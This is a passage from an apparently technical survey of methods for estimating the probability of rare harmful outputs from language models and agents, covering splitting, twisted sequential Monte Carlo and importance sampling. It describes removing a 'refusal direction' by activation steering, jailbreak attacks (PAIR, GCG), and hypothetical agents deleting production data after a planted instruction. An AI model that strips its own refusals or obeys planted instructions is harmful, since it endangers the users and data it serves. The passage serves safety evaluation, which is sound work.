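An estimate of one in a million would then imply that the true probability is above one in 20 million, but it would not rule out a true probability of one in 1,000. The paper's appendix calls the reported probability "a statistically valid upper bound", but the inequality gives only a lower bound on the true probability. A method that always returned zero would satisfy the inequality. A bound on underestimates would be more useful for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

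The proof also assumes that the fraction recorded at each level is, on average, no higher than the true conditional probability. The algorithm records a fixed fraction, such as 0.1, and sets the level from the sample, so by chance the true value will be below 0.1 about half the time. With 20,000 independent particles, the two values typically differ by about 2% per level, which is small compared with a factor of 20. Ties or poorly mixing chains could make the difference much larger.

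### Labels for an event nobody has seen

Both the score and the correction need examples of the failure. The best direction in *SCARCE* needed no labels, but its threshold was a percentile of known jailbreaks' scores, and measuring recall also requires known jailbreaks. If a behaviour has never occurred, the examples have to be obtained another way.

One source of labelled responses is a less safe version of the same model. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri point out that developers usually have variants with less safety training, which often show behaviours that are rare in the final model. Reviewers could label these variants' responses and train a classifier on them. But safety training may remove the most obvious failures first and leave subtler ones, in which case recall measured on the variants would be too high for the final model. Changing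 the attack from PAIR to GCG put the correction off by about 40%, even though the target model stayed the same.

Another approach is to label the final particles, retrain the classifier on them and run splitting again. This should remove many false positives, because they make up most of what reviewers see. It is less likely to reveal a new kind of harm, since the particles come from regions where the old score was high. *Adaptive Reduced Multilevel Splitting* reports a similar problem in a method that refines its approximate score as it runs. In one test, 40% of the estimates were wrongly zero however many times the method updated the score, because it gathered new data only in regions unrelated to the event.

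Labelling a random sample of unflagged responses would reveal new kinds of harm without relying on the score, but only fairly common ones. If reviewers found no harm in 3,000 such responses, they could be 95% confident that the rate of missed harm was below one in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million labels.

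## Can the guide be learned when the event is almost never seen?

A harm classifier rates the text already written, while the ideal guide, the prefix value, depends on text the model has yet to write. Several groups have instead trained a network to approximate the prefix value. Such a network can also steer the choice of each token, which the weighted ensemble never does. But it has to learn from examples of the event, and there are hardly any when the event is rare.

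### What a perfect guide would do

Write h for the prefix so far and hv for the same prefix followed by the token v. If we knew the exact prefix value ψ, we could draw each token with probability

q(v | h) = p(v | h) × ψ(hv) / ψ(h).

These probabilities add up to one because the average value over the possible next tokens equals the current value. In the earlier example, a prefix had a value of 1% and one continuation in ten raised it to 9%. The new sampler would choose that continuation 0.1 × (9% / 1%) = 90% of the time.

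Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel. If A is the event and P(A) is its probability, the sampler produces each response x in A with probability p(x)/P(A) and never produces a response outside A. Every response would therefore have importance weight P(A), so a single response would give P(A) exactly and the estimate would have no variance.

Anyone able to run this sampler would already know P(A), because it is the value of ψ at the empty prefix. Knowing ψ only up to a constant factor would also be enough to find P(A). The true value of ψ is 1 at the end of any response in the event, so evaluating the scaled function there would give the factor.

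Perfect values would help less if they were used only to decide which prefixes to copy. The original model would still generate the tokens, so the number of copies that take the 9% continuation would vary from run to run.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo is the general name for methods that extend a population of particles step by step, weight them and resample them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, added a learned twist function ψ̂, which approximates the prefix value up to a constant. For each length, the twist defines a target distribution over prefixes,

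π(h) ∝ p(h) ψ̂(h),

in which prefixes with better prospects are more common. For complete responses, an indicator replaces the twist. It equals 1 inside the event and 0 outside, so the final target is the original distribution restricted to the event. The constant that normalises this target is the sum of p(x) over all responses in the event, which is P(A). The algorithm estimates it as follows.

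1. Start K empty prefixes and set the twist of the empty prefix to 1.
2. Extend each prefix h by a token v drawn from a proposal distribution q.
3. Give the new prefix the weight [p(v | h) / q(v | h)] × [ψ̂(hv) / ψ̂(h)]. At the last token, use the indicator instead of ψ̂(hv).
4. Record the average weight. Unless the responses are complete, draw K prefixes with replacement in proportion to their weights and return to step 2.
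5. Multiply the recorded averages together.

Each average estimates the ratio between the normalising constants of two successive targets, much as each fraction in splitting estimates one conditional probability.

The proposal can be the original model, but Zhao and colleagues warn that this may require a large population. They prefer q(v | h) ∝ p(v | h) ψ̂(hv), which minimises the variance of the weights at that step. This proposal needs a twist value for every token in the vocabulary, so they design the network to output all of them at once. At the last token, the exact version would require running the harm classifier on every possible ending, so they use a learned approximation and correct for it in the weight.

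A bad twist does not bias the estimate. If the twist's value for a prefix is ten times too high, resampling makes ten times too many copies of that prefix, but each copy's next weight is divided by the same inflated value and so is ten times too small. The twists cancel along any path, so the product of the weights is p(x)/q(x) for a response in the event and zero for any other.

### Learning a twist from hits

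Zhao and colleagues train the twist by contrastive twist learning. For each length, the method minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the openings of responses in the event to the twisted target. This divergence is the average, over those openings, of the logarithm of their true probability divided by their probability under the target. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and large when the target gives very little probability to openings that do lead to the event. Each training step moves the network's parameters in the direction

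(average of ∇log ψ̂ over openings of responses in the event) − (average of ∇log ψ̂ over openings drawn from the current twisted target).

The update raises the twist on openings that led to the event and lowers it on openings that the twist already favours. Once the two groups have the same distribution, the increases and decreases cancel. A single output containing the event provides a training example at every length, because each of its prefixes is an opening that led to the event.

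Negative examples are easy to get. For positive ones, Zhao and colleagues suggest running the original model and keeping the responses in the event, which takes 1/P(A) responses on average for each one kept. Alternatively, the method can draw responses from the current sampler and weight them according to the true final target. If none of these responses is in the event, every weight is zero and the first term cannot be computed.

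Other ways of learning a twist have the same weakness. One trains a network to predict from a prefix whether the finished response will be in the event. Another, borrowed from reinforcement learning, trains the twist of each prefix to match the average twist over its possible next tokens. If the training data contain no hits, a twist that is practically zero everywhere satisfies both objectives.

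### How much the missing hits matter

In the toxic-story experiments, Liu and colleagues trained twisted sequential Monte Carlo on the cabinet opening with so few samples that, if drawn directly, they would have had an 88% chance of containing no toxic story. The trained sampler still produced toxic stories about 45% of the time, so it must have learned from something other than toxic examples, presumably the classifier's continuous score.

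Training went worse on the jailbreak requests: with 768 training samples, the trained sampler produced harmful responses less often than the original model. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to the disinformation request 2.6% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the trained sampler. For hate and harassment, the rate fell from 3.8% to 1.2%. The method's average estimates were 54% and 79% too low, respectively.

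Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested what training can achieve when the only signal is whether a response is in the event. For each of 20 real user prompts, they drew 50 million responses of up to 50 tokens from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They searched the responses for seven behaviours that a simple text pattern can detect, such as profanity or a mention of goblins, and chose 21 tasks with probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in ten. Each method had to build a sampler that showed the behaviour at least 10% of the time. The researchers then compared the sampler's hits with those from the original model.

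Contrastive twist learning and four other published training methods almost never beat plain fine-tuning on hits from the original model. With small budgets, all six methods, including fine-tuning, usually missed the 10% threshold. The worst results mostly came from the rarest tasks, where there were few hits to learn from. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on genuine hits worked as well as their method or better, but they judged it less efficient. Xun and colleagues attribute that judgement to the graded signal the twist received during training.

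Fine-tuning on hits is little help to someone who wants a single probability, because the direct sampling needed to collect enough hits for training already gives a nearly adequate estimate. On one profanity task, where the probability was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, Xun and colleagues used 3.7 million model runs to build the fine-tuned sampler. If nearly all of those runs were draws from the original model, they contained about 200 hits, and counting them would give the probability to within about 7%.

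### Training through a series of commoner events

Splitting's levels can provide positive examples sooner. Zixuan Liu, Fangzheng Wu, Brian Summa and Zizhan Zheng use them in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (2026). According to Xun and colleagues, the method applies contrastive twist learning to a curriculum of samples with progressively higher classifier scores.

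Suppose the event has a probability of one in a million, and six levels each multiply the probability by 0.1. Among 1,000 ordinary responses, about 100 pass the first level, which is enough to begin training a twist that makes such responses common. If that twist works well, about a tenth of the responses it helps produce also pass the second level, and these train the next twist. Each stage needs about 1,000 responses to supply 100 examples, while collecting 100 examples of the final event directly would take about 100 million responses.

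The arithmetic and the dependence on the score are the same as for splitting. But when a splitting population loses low-scoring kinds of harm, it loses them only for that run, whereas a network trained without them may steer every later run away from them.

Xun and colleagues left the multilevel method out of their benchmark because they consider graded scores unrealistic for most behaviours. They argue that an agent either tries to hack a website or does not, and that any intermediate signal needs careful design for each behaviour. The weighted-ensemble experiments they ran with Gustavo Didier include ordinary twisted sequential Monte Carlo but not the multilevel version, so neither comparison shows how much the levels help.

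For some events, a program can measure progress without any training. *LatticeBridge* (2026) applies twisted sequential Monte Carlo to text with a required structure, and an automaton tracks how much of the structure each prefix has completed. The method also copies the best prefixes at scheduled checkpoints. But it uses a small recurrent network rather than a large language model, and it returns the best sequence it finds instead of a probability.

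### Retraining the model on its own output

Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, make the event less rare by changing the model rather than redefining the event. They learn a twist, generate responses with it, fine-tune the language model on those responses, and then learn a new twist for the fine-tuned model. Unusual responses become more common in each round, so the next twist has more examples to learn from.

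Fine-tuning changes p(x), so the method has to correct the target. If φ(x) is the original preference for a response, round m uses

φ(x) × p₀(x) / pₘ(x),

where p₀ is the original model and pₘ the fine-tuned one. Multiplying this by pₘ(x) gives back p₀(x)φ(x), so the target stays the same in every round.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on toxic stories from TinyStories-33M. Their target weights each story by the tenth power of a classifier's probability that it is toxic, with no sharp threshold. Rejection sampling from the original model accepted only 0.06% of stories. Over two rounds, the samples became more toxic and approached the target's diversity. The KL divergence from the target to the learned proposal fell from 7.97 to 7.03 and then to 7.02.

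Those divergences are less impressive than the samples. The acceptance rate and the average toxicity of accepted stories, 0.91, imply that the original model's divergence from the target is at most about 6.5. If all the figures describe stories of the same length, none of the learned proposals was closer to the target than the model they started from. A proposal can produce toxic stories often and still have a high divergence if it makes many of the target's stories very unlikely. Resampling can partly correct this, but such gaps in coverage make probability estimates less reliable. Kim and colleagues measured sample quality and did not estimate an event's probability.

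The first round also needs a signal, because with a yes-or-no event and no hits, the model would have no successful responses to train on. An acceptance rate of 0.06% still gives about one example per 1,700 stories, far more than a one-in-a-million event would.

### Working backwards from the event

Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, get their training examples by starting simulations inside the rare region. Their method applies to reversible Markov chains, whose behaviour at equilibrium looks statistically the same forwards and backwards. They let the chain run from the rare region and keep the runs that end in the ordinary starting region. Read in reverse, these are exact samples of the rare paths. For a fixed number of steps,

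π(start) × P(start to rare) = π(rare) × P(rare to start),

where π is the equilibrium probability of each region. For example, suppose that the rare region has 10⁻⁸ times the equilibrium probability of the starting region, and that 30% of the runs from it end in the starting region. The forward probability is then 3 × 10⁻⁹, but three simulations in ten provide a training path.

From these paths they learn a proposal and a twist. They tested the method on a model of a material separating into two phases and on a small molecule, alanine tripeptide, but not on a language model. On the phase-separation model, the learned proposal without resampling gave more accurate answers than splitting did with the same amount of computation. On the molecule, whose paths had 16,000 steps, resampling was necessary. With resampling, the method needed less computation per question than adaptive multilevel splitting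 when the starting region was small.

Their analysis shows why long paths need resampling. If κ is the KL divergence from the true rare paths to the proposal, importance sampling with N samples has a relative variance of at least (e^κ − 1)/N. If the path is split into L blocks that contribute equally to the divergence, resampling at the end of each block lowers this bound to L(e^(κ/L) − 1)/N for large N. At κ = 7, about the level of Kim and colleagues' refined proposals, the bound is roughly 1,100/N without resampling and 12/N with seven blocks. Errors in the twist add further variance.

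The same accumulation affects text. Xun and colleagues also tested two behaviours that needed a language model as judge, encouraging the user to commit suicide and claiming to have a body, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse than on the 50-token tasks, even though the events were not especially rare, with probabilities of about one in 4,500 and one in 1,200. They give the greater length as one reason, because the divergence adds up over tokens.

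Text generation has no reverse process like the one Fan and colleagues use, but it would not need one to find the route to a harmful response, because the route is the sequence of the response's prefixes. The hard part is sampling harmful responses with the same relative frequencies as the model produces them. Fan and colleagues can treat sampling inside the rare region as a separate problem, but for a language model it is most of the original problem.

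A partial substitute would be to find one harmful response with a jailbreak and then run a cut-and-regenerate chain from it, rejecting every response outside the event. The chain preserves the target distribution, so its output could train a twist without waiting for direct sampling to produce a harmful response. But the chain might only ever produce the kind of harm it started with. Xun and colleagues leave open whether easily obtained examples from outside the model's ordinary output can train a faithful sampler.

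### Which errors bias the estimate

Poor training examples do not bias the final estimate as long as the sampler can still produce every response in the event. Fan and colleagues prove this for twists that are positive and fixed independently of the particles in the final run. Poor examples do increase the estimate's variance, and this increase can be hard to detect.

Suppose the event consists of two equally likely kinds of response, but the training examples contained only one of them. The learned sampler handles that kind perfectly but produces the other only once in 1,000 responses. A run of 100 responses then has a 90% chance of missing the other kind entirely, and every run that misses it gives the same estimate, half the true probability. A run that includes one such response gives an estimate about 5.5 times the true probability. The average over all runs is correct, but five repeated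 runs would probably all give the same wrong estimate.

The estimate is biased when the same samples are used both to choose the twist and to compute the estimate. Suppose an investigator tries ten candidate twists, each in a short run whose estimate is zero 90% of the time and ten times the true probability otherwise. Each estimate is unbiased, but if the investigator picks the twist with the highest estimate and reports that estimate, the reported value averages 6.5 times the true probability. Computing a new estimate for the chosen twist from fresh samples removes the bias.

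The twist can change during a run. Like the bins of the weighted ensemble, it can depend on tokens already written, because its value still cancels from the later weights. But it must not depend on how the current responses turn out, because a twist retrained on finished responses and then applied to their prefixes would favour the responses already known to have succeeded.

Keeping training and estimation separate takes a lot of compute. In the toxic-story experiments, training used so much of the budget that a trained sampler had to be 3.5 times as efficient per sample as direct sampling to match it overall. On the opening about the cabinet, twisted sequential Monte Carlo was only about 1.6 times as efficient per sample in its final run, so it was less efficient than direct sampling once training was counted.

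The training compute matters less if one trained network can be reused for many problems, as Fan and colleagues' network can for different starting points. Similarly, a twist that worked across thousands of prompts could spread its training compute over all of them.

Training samples can also contribute to the estimate if training proceeds in stages. Each stage's sampler depends only on earlier stages, so fresh samples from it give an unbiased estimate, and averaging these estimates with weights chosen in advance is also unbiased. Weighting the stages by their apparent precision would bias the result, because stages that missed the rarest and most heavily weighted responses would look the most precise, and the combined estimate would tend to be too low.

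## Can splitting be used on agents?

At each step of an agent's run, the model writes a command, a tool executes it, and the output is added to the context for the next step. Liu and colleagues designed their weighted ensemble for single responses to a fixed prompt, but it would also work on agents if each particle were an unfinished run.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a splitting estimate of how often a language model agent does something harmful. The closest studies restart agents partway through a run or predict whether an unfinished run will complete its task. These studies examine ordinary task failures, which are common, so they show whether restarting and prediction work but not whether these techniques can measure rare harm.

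### What the probability covers

Suppose a task x comes from a distribution D. At step t, the agent reads the transcript so far, h_{t−1}, and writes an action a_t. The environment then returns an observation o_t and moves from state s_{t−1} to state s_t. The probability of the whole run is

D(x) × ∏_t p(a_t | h_{t−1}) × e(o_t, s_t | s_{t−1}, a_t),

where p is the agent's distribution over actions and e describes the tools, the websites and any simulated user. Adding this up over all runs in which the event happens gives the probability of the event. A simulated user is often another language model, so its replies are random too.

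As with a chatbot, fixing any of these sources of randomness changes the probability being estimated. Yang and colleagues give agents as a motivation for their work, but they hold the input fixed and test only on text from GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2.

In ordinary text generation, the prompt and prefix make up the complete state, but an agent's transcript does not. Two runs can have identical transcripts even if a background process has filled the disk in only one of them. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a complete state as one that includes the environment, the history the agent can see and the number of steps it has left.

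### Saving and restarting a run

| Splitting needs | What provides it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A state it can restore | A snapshot of the context, files, running processes, outside services and remaining steps | Live websites, sent emails, payments, databases that several copies share |
| Fresh randomness after copying | New random seeds for the model, the simulated user and the tools | Greedy decoding in a fixed environment, cached replies |
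| A score for unfinished runs | Visible steps towards the event, or a good predictor of it | Failures decided in a single step, warning signs that appear too late |

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* that restarting is practical for coding agents. Their main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests for each solution. To restart a failed run from the middle, they opened a fresh container (an isolated software environment) and ran the recorded commands again, checking the output and changed files against the recording after each command. They saved the container every five or ten steps. A continuation then received the old messages, a new random seed and only the remaining steps. The containers had no network access.

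This procedure reproduced 70 of 94 runs. The others printed values that changed each time, and Shen and colleagues dropped them. Dropping such runs would bias a probability estimate if harm were more or less common among them than among the rest. Splitting could avoid the problem by saving each container during the original run instead of rebuilding it later. However, a saved container image normally includes files but not running processes. If the agent had started a server, the tester would need a snapshot of the whole virtual machine, including its memory.

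A copy also needs to start with the same number of remaining steps as the original run. In the main experiment, 31% of the continuations ran out of steps. A copy with a fresh allowance would have more time to finish its task or cause harm, so its results would not belong in the same estimate.

Live services are harder to handle because a tester cannot return a shopping site to its state of ten minutes ago or unsend an email. A simulated site or mail server can be reset, but the estimate then applies to the simulation, and the calculator-hacking forecast showed how large the resulting error can be. For dangerous events, some simulation is unavoidable, because it would be unsafe to connect a thousand copies of an agent to a real company database when the agent is about to delete the data.

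Copying also avoids repeating the early part of a run. If the shared beginning uses C_p compute and each continuation uses C_c, then K runs use C_p + KC_c instead of K(C_p + C_c). For example, 100 copies made halfway through a 60-step run take 3,030 steps instead of 6,000. Zhao, Chen and colleagues use this saving to train agents, but they also insert an action from a successful run into each new branch. A probability estimate would have to correct for this, because the agent might rarely choose that action itself.

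### A failure in three visible stages

Suppose a coding agent can delete a company's production database only by finding the password, opening a connection and then running a destructive command. Each stage has a 1 in 100 chance of happening once the previous one has happened, so the probability of the whole failure is one in a million. A simple program can recognise all three stages in the log.

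The tester starts 1,000 runs in a simulated company. About ten find the password, and the tester saves each of them at that moment. The tester then makes 1,000 copies, choosing among the saved runs at random, and continues each copy until it either connects to the database or ends. About ten connect. The tester copies these in the same way and counts how many of the last 1,000 runs delete the data. If the three counts were 12, 9 and 11, the estimate would be

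0.012 × 0.009 × 0.011 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

Adding the relative variances of the three fractions gives

3 × 0.99 / (0.01 × 1,000) = 0.297,

so the relative standard error is about 0.54. Direct sampling would need about 3.4 million runs to match it. Splitting uses 3,000, even if we count every partial run as a full one.

This calculation assumes that every run that reaches a stage has the same chance of reaching the next. Suppose instead that a tenth of the runs that find the password are reckless and connect 10% of the time, while the rest never connect. The average is still 1 in 100, but only about one of the 1,000 original runs will be reckless and find the password. In 37% of experiments there will be none, and the estimate will be zero. The relative standard error rises to about 1.1. A score that also detected recklessness would help.

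### When the stages are hidden

The table covers cases where the program can no longer detect some of the stages. The same 3,000 runs are divided equally among the stages it can still detect, including the deletion.

| Visible before the deletion | Relative standard error | Direct runs for the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Password and connection | 0.54 | 3.4 million |
| Password only | 2.6 | 150,000 |
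| Neither | 18 | 3,000 |

If neither stage is visible, splitting has nothing to select on and is no better than direct sampling. The estimate will be zero in 99.7% of experiments. Yang and colleagues give a similar example, a combination of tool calls that deletes important data. This outcome is easy to define as yes or no, but that definition gives no way to score a run that hasn't deleted the data yet.

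Some failures have no earlier stages. An agent might have the same tiny chance of writing a destructive command at every ordinary step. No guide could then rank unfinished runs by risk, though checkpoints inside the command might still help. The risk would rise when the model wrote the word for deletion and again when it began the name of the production database, so the tester could split the run at those points.

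A rare input causes a different problem. Suppose one task in a million contains a planted instruction that always makes the agent delete the data. A set of 1,000 starting tasks has a 0.1% chance of including such a task, and copying runs of other tasks will never add one. The tester would have to search over tasks, which has the difficulties described earlier for prompts. If the instruction instead appears in a random search result during the run, copies can encounter it when the simulator draws new results for them, but not when the simulator replays a recording that lacks the instruction.

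### Where coding agents lose a task

Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to find where failed runs go wrong. They defined a prefix's value as the chance that the agent would still succeed from there, so a failure appears as a fall in value. For 47 failed runs, they started eight continuations from each saved point, then searched for the steps where the value fell most and ran up to 32 continuations on either side of them. Estimating each value curve took 331 continuations on average.

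Four judges, all OpenAI models, read the complete transcripts and named the first mistake. At 66% of the steps they named, the measured chance of success did not drop. Only 7 of their 188 answers identified the step with the largest drop. Results were similar for a second agent, based on a smaller Qwen model, with no drop at 63% of the steps tested.

The comparisons could have missed small drops, because many used only 16 continuations on each side. At a success rate of about 30%, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 16 percentage points. But large drops were uncommon, with only four of the 95 distinct steps that the judges named showing a drop of 20 points or more.

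The important steps were usually earlier and less conspicuous. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in success rate came no later than the agent's first edit, and in 81% of these steps the agent only read something. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and settled on the wrong part of the program. Of the continuations started before that step, 9 of 32 succeeded, compared with none of the 32 started after it.

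A judge that looks for visible mistakes would therefore be a poor guide for splitting. Splitting would often copy runs at steps where the risk had not changed, or after the outcome was settled. The judge would also have less information than Shen and colleagues' judges, because it would see only the unfinished run. Even with complete transcripts, the two GPT-6 judges found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

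More encouragingly, the chance of success declined over several steps in 30 of the 47 runs, with no single step responsible for most of the loss. A gradual decline offers several places to split, if the guide can detect it. In the other 17, one drop accounted for at least half of the loss.

These curves describe common failures, though, because Shen and colleagues chose tasks on which between two and six of eight ordinary runs succeeded. Repeated continuation would show little about rare harm. A prefix that raised the chance of harm from one in a million to one in a thousand would be an excellent one to copy, but 32 continuations from it would still have a 97% chance of containing no harm.

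### Predicting how an unfinished run will end

A trained predictor can rate a prefix without running continuations. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) convert each action and observation into a list of numbers with a fixed text encoder. A small network then measures whether a new run is closer to known successes or to known failures on the same task.

This approach reached an AUROC of up to 0.95 on complete runs from three benchmarks. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The network can also rate unfinished runs. Gill and colleagues used it to stop runs whose outcome already seemed clear, which reduced the computation needed to train an agent by up to 47%.

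*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scores unfinished runs of web agents by counting signs of trouble, such as loops, repeated actions and errors, and by checking whether the agent gives consistent answers when asked several times what it would do next. With both kinds of signal, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on websites in reproducible containers and from 0.74 to 0.85 on live ones. A tester may therefore have a usable score on a live website but no way to restore the site's state.

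Pan and colleagues had a judge mark the first serious uncorrected error in each failed run, and they labelled every prefix from that point on as failing. They did not measure the chance of failure from each prefix, so the AUROC figures show how well the predictor reproduces labels similar to those that Shen and colleagues found unreliable. Human labels might not be much better. Shen and colleagues tested ten steps that a human annotator had named, and the chance of success did not drop at five of them.

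Even if AUROC figures of this size were accurate, a single round of copying would bring only a modest gain. Suppose that the scores of runs heading for the event and the scores of all other runs are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that their means are d standard deviations apart. For a rare event, Liu and colleagues' variance formula then implies that resampling once, with the best possible allocation, reduces the variance by a factor of at most exp(d²/4). This limit is 1.7 for an AUROC of 0.85 and 3.9 for an AUROC of 0.95.

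Using several checkpoints can multiply these gains. A score that isolates a small group of dangerous runs can also give much larger gains. In the three-stage example, knowing which runs have found the password gives an AUROC of 0.995 and a possible 100-fold reduction from one round of copying.

These predictors also depend on failures being common. Gill and colleagues discarded every task on which ten trial runs all succeeded or all failed, which would remove almost any task with a one-in-a-million failure. Their method needs at least one labelled failure for each new task. Loops and errors are signs that an agent is struggling, but an agent that deletes the wrong database might work smoothly up to that point.

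### Copying the most promising runs

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to splitting on agents. Its method runs 15 copies of an agent in parallel on shopping, science and crafting tasks. At chosen steps, a trained predictor estimates each copy's future reward, and the algorithm duplicates promising copies and drops weak ones. The method doesn't need token probabilities, so it works with commercial models such as GPT-5.1.

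Hwang and colleagues aim to find one high-scoring run and do not estimate a probability. In principle, a tester could make harm the target and multiply the average weights together to estimate its probability, as in twisted sequential Monte Carlo, but the same shortage of examples would make the predictor hard to train.

Their experiments suggest how much this training matters. With the trained predictor, the best run scored higher than the best of 15 independent runs in eight of nine combinations of task and model. When they instead asked a language model without this training to rate the unfinished runs, the results were better than those of independent runs in four combinations, worse in four and equal in one.

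A predictor trained on one agent can help another. On the shopping tasks, the best of 15 independent runs by GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.40. Using a predictor trained on Llama-3.2-11B to choose which runs to copy raised the score to 0.47, and a predictor trained on GPT-4.1-mini's own runs raised it to 0.49. A predictor trained on a variant with less safety training might also work on the safer agent, but Hwang and colleagues tested transfer only for success at ordinary tasks.

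### Bounds for conversations

Conversations with a simulated user avoid many of these practical problems. If the conversation uses no outside tools, a snapshot needs only the transcript and the simulated user's state.

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a model gives a catastrophic response at any point in such a conversation. For each harmful goal, such as making a toxin, they collect 100 related but less harmful questions and define several ways of drawing a sequence of them. One method tends to pick a question closer to the goal after the model answers and one further away after it refuses.

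They use direct sampling, with 50 conversations for each goal and method, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the typical interval under the most effective method is 72% to 94%. For Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological harm, it is 0.1% to 10.6%.

A sample of 50 conversations can show that a model fails often, but it can't show that failures are rare, because the confidence interval for the failure rate extends to 7.1% even if none of the conversations is harmful.

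*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) instead derives a lower limit on the probability that a conversation stays safe. If every turn is safe with probability at least q, whatever came before, then k turns are all safe with probability at least q^k. With q at 99%, this limit falls to 61% after 50 turns. The method roughly doubles the simple limit by grouping similar states of the conversation.

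In tests on six models, the observed safety was higher than these limits, as expected. But the limits are not very informative about rare harm unless the guarantee for each turn is extremely strong. To keep the limit on harm below one in a million over 50 turns, the simple formula would require a guarantee that the chance of harm in each turn is below about one in 50 million.

Wang and colleagues' adaptive conversations seem well suited to splitting. The score could combine how close the last question was to the harmful goal with whether the model answered it. After a split, each copy would draw new questions and responses. In some of their other methods, all the questions are fixed before the conversation begins, so copies would differ only in the model's responses. Splitting would still be valid, but the copies would vary less.

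## How do other estimators of rare outputs compare?

Splitting leaves the model under test unchanged and only selects which prompts or prefixes to develop further. Most other methods use a second model that misbehaves more often. Importance sampling weights each response to correct for the difference between the two models. Extrapolation measures how the failure rate falls as the second model is made more like the model under test, then extends the trend to the model under test itself.

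### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

LMTailRisk, the importance sampling method from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, draws k responses from an unsafe version q of the original model p. It estimates the probability of harm for a prompt c as

(1/k) × Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c),

where h is 1 if a judge rates the response harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful response, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a hit.

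The method makes the model unsafe by activation steering, which changes a network's activations as it runs. It subtracts the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a "refusal direction". Removing part of each activation along this direction makes refusals less likely. To produce flattery or invented facts, the method adds a direction instead.

Strong steering produces more harm but also makes the weights more uneven. Two further settings keep the unsafe version closer to the original model. One mixes the two models' probabilities at every token. The other switches to the original model after a fixed number of tokens, so only the opening affects the weight. This suits refusals because the first few words often determine whether a model refuses. The method tries a grid of settings on a tenth of the requests and uses the best combination for all of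 them.

The study tested five open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 random samples. Importance sampling matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, while 500 direct samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful response.

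The reference values are least reliable at that end of the range. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 direct samples yield one hit on average, so the reference has a relative error of about 100%. The comparison also excluded requests with no hits. At 10⁻⁴, this exclusion would remove 37% of requests, and the remaining references would average about 1.6 times the true value.

Some estimates are far too low to check by direct sampling. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², and a rewording with the same meaning raised it to 1.5 × 10⁻³. Direct samples broadly agreed with the high estimates for reworded requests. The low estimates could be correct, but importance sampling also gives a low estimate when the unsafe version misses the main way the original model produces harmful output.

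### Missed routes and long responses

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, survey the ways in which such weights fail. If the second process can never take a step that the original can, the samples contain no information about what follows that step, and collecting more of them does not help. If it can take every step but with different probabilities, the differences multiply. When the ratio at each step is independent and has variance v, the average squared weight after T steps is

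(1 + v)^T.

With v = 0.05, this is about 130 after 100 tokens and 270,000 after 256. An estimate's error depends only on the weights of responses in the event. Those weights may vary less, but they are also products over tokens.

Mixing the models at every token solves only the first problem. If the original model supplies a tenth of the probability at each token, no single ratio can exceed 10, but the weight of a 20-token response can still reach 10²⁰. A safer design would choose one of the two models at random for each whole response, using the original a tenth of the time, and calculate the weight from the response's probability under this mixture. No weight could then exceed 10, and the variance would be at most about ten times that of direct sampling.

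Splitting along generation has no such ratios, because the original model writes every token. It can still miss a route by chance, as it did in the runs whose average was 88% too low.

### Training a copy to misbehave

Iterative Unalignment, which Yang and colleagues introduced in September 2026, changes the weights of a copy of the model instead of its activations. The aim is to make the event common without changing the relative frequencies of the responses within it. If r is the share of the copy's responses that fall in the event, the relative variance of an estimate from N responses is

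(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here χ² measures how much the mix of responses within the event differs between the copy and the original. It is zero if both produce those responses in the same proportions.

Training repeats four steps.

1. Draw 128 responses from the current copy.
2. Compute a surrogate, a differentiable quantity that should rise as the event becomes more likely. For the appearance of a particular token, this is the token's average log-probability over all positions.
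3. Adjust the copy's weights to raise the surrogate, minus a penalty for moving its next-token probabilities away from the original's.
4. Strengthen the penalty if the importance weights in the batch are too uneven, and relax it otherwise. Once a tenth of the batch falls in the event, consider only the weights of those responses.

After 300 rounds, the method freezes the copy and draws fresh responses for the estimate. Its target for the unevenness within the event corresponds to χ² = 9. At that value, if 30% of the copy's responses were in the event, 128 fresh responses would give a relative error of about 50%.

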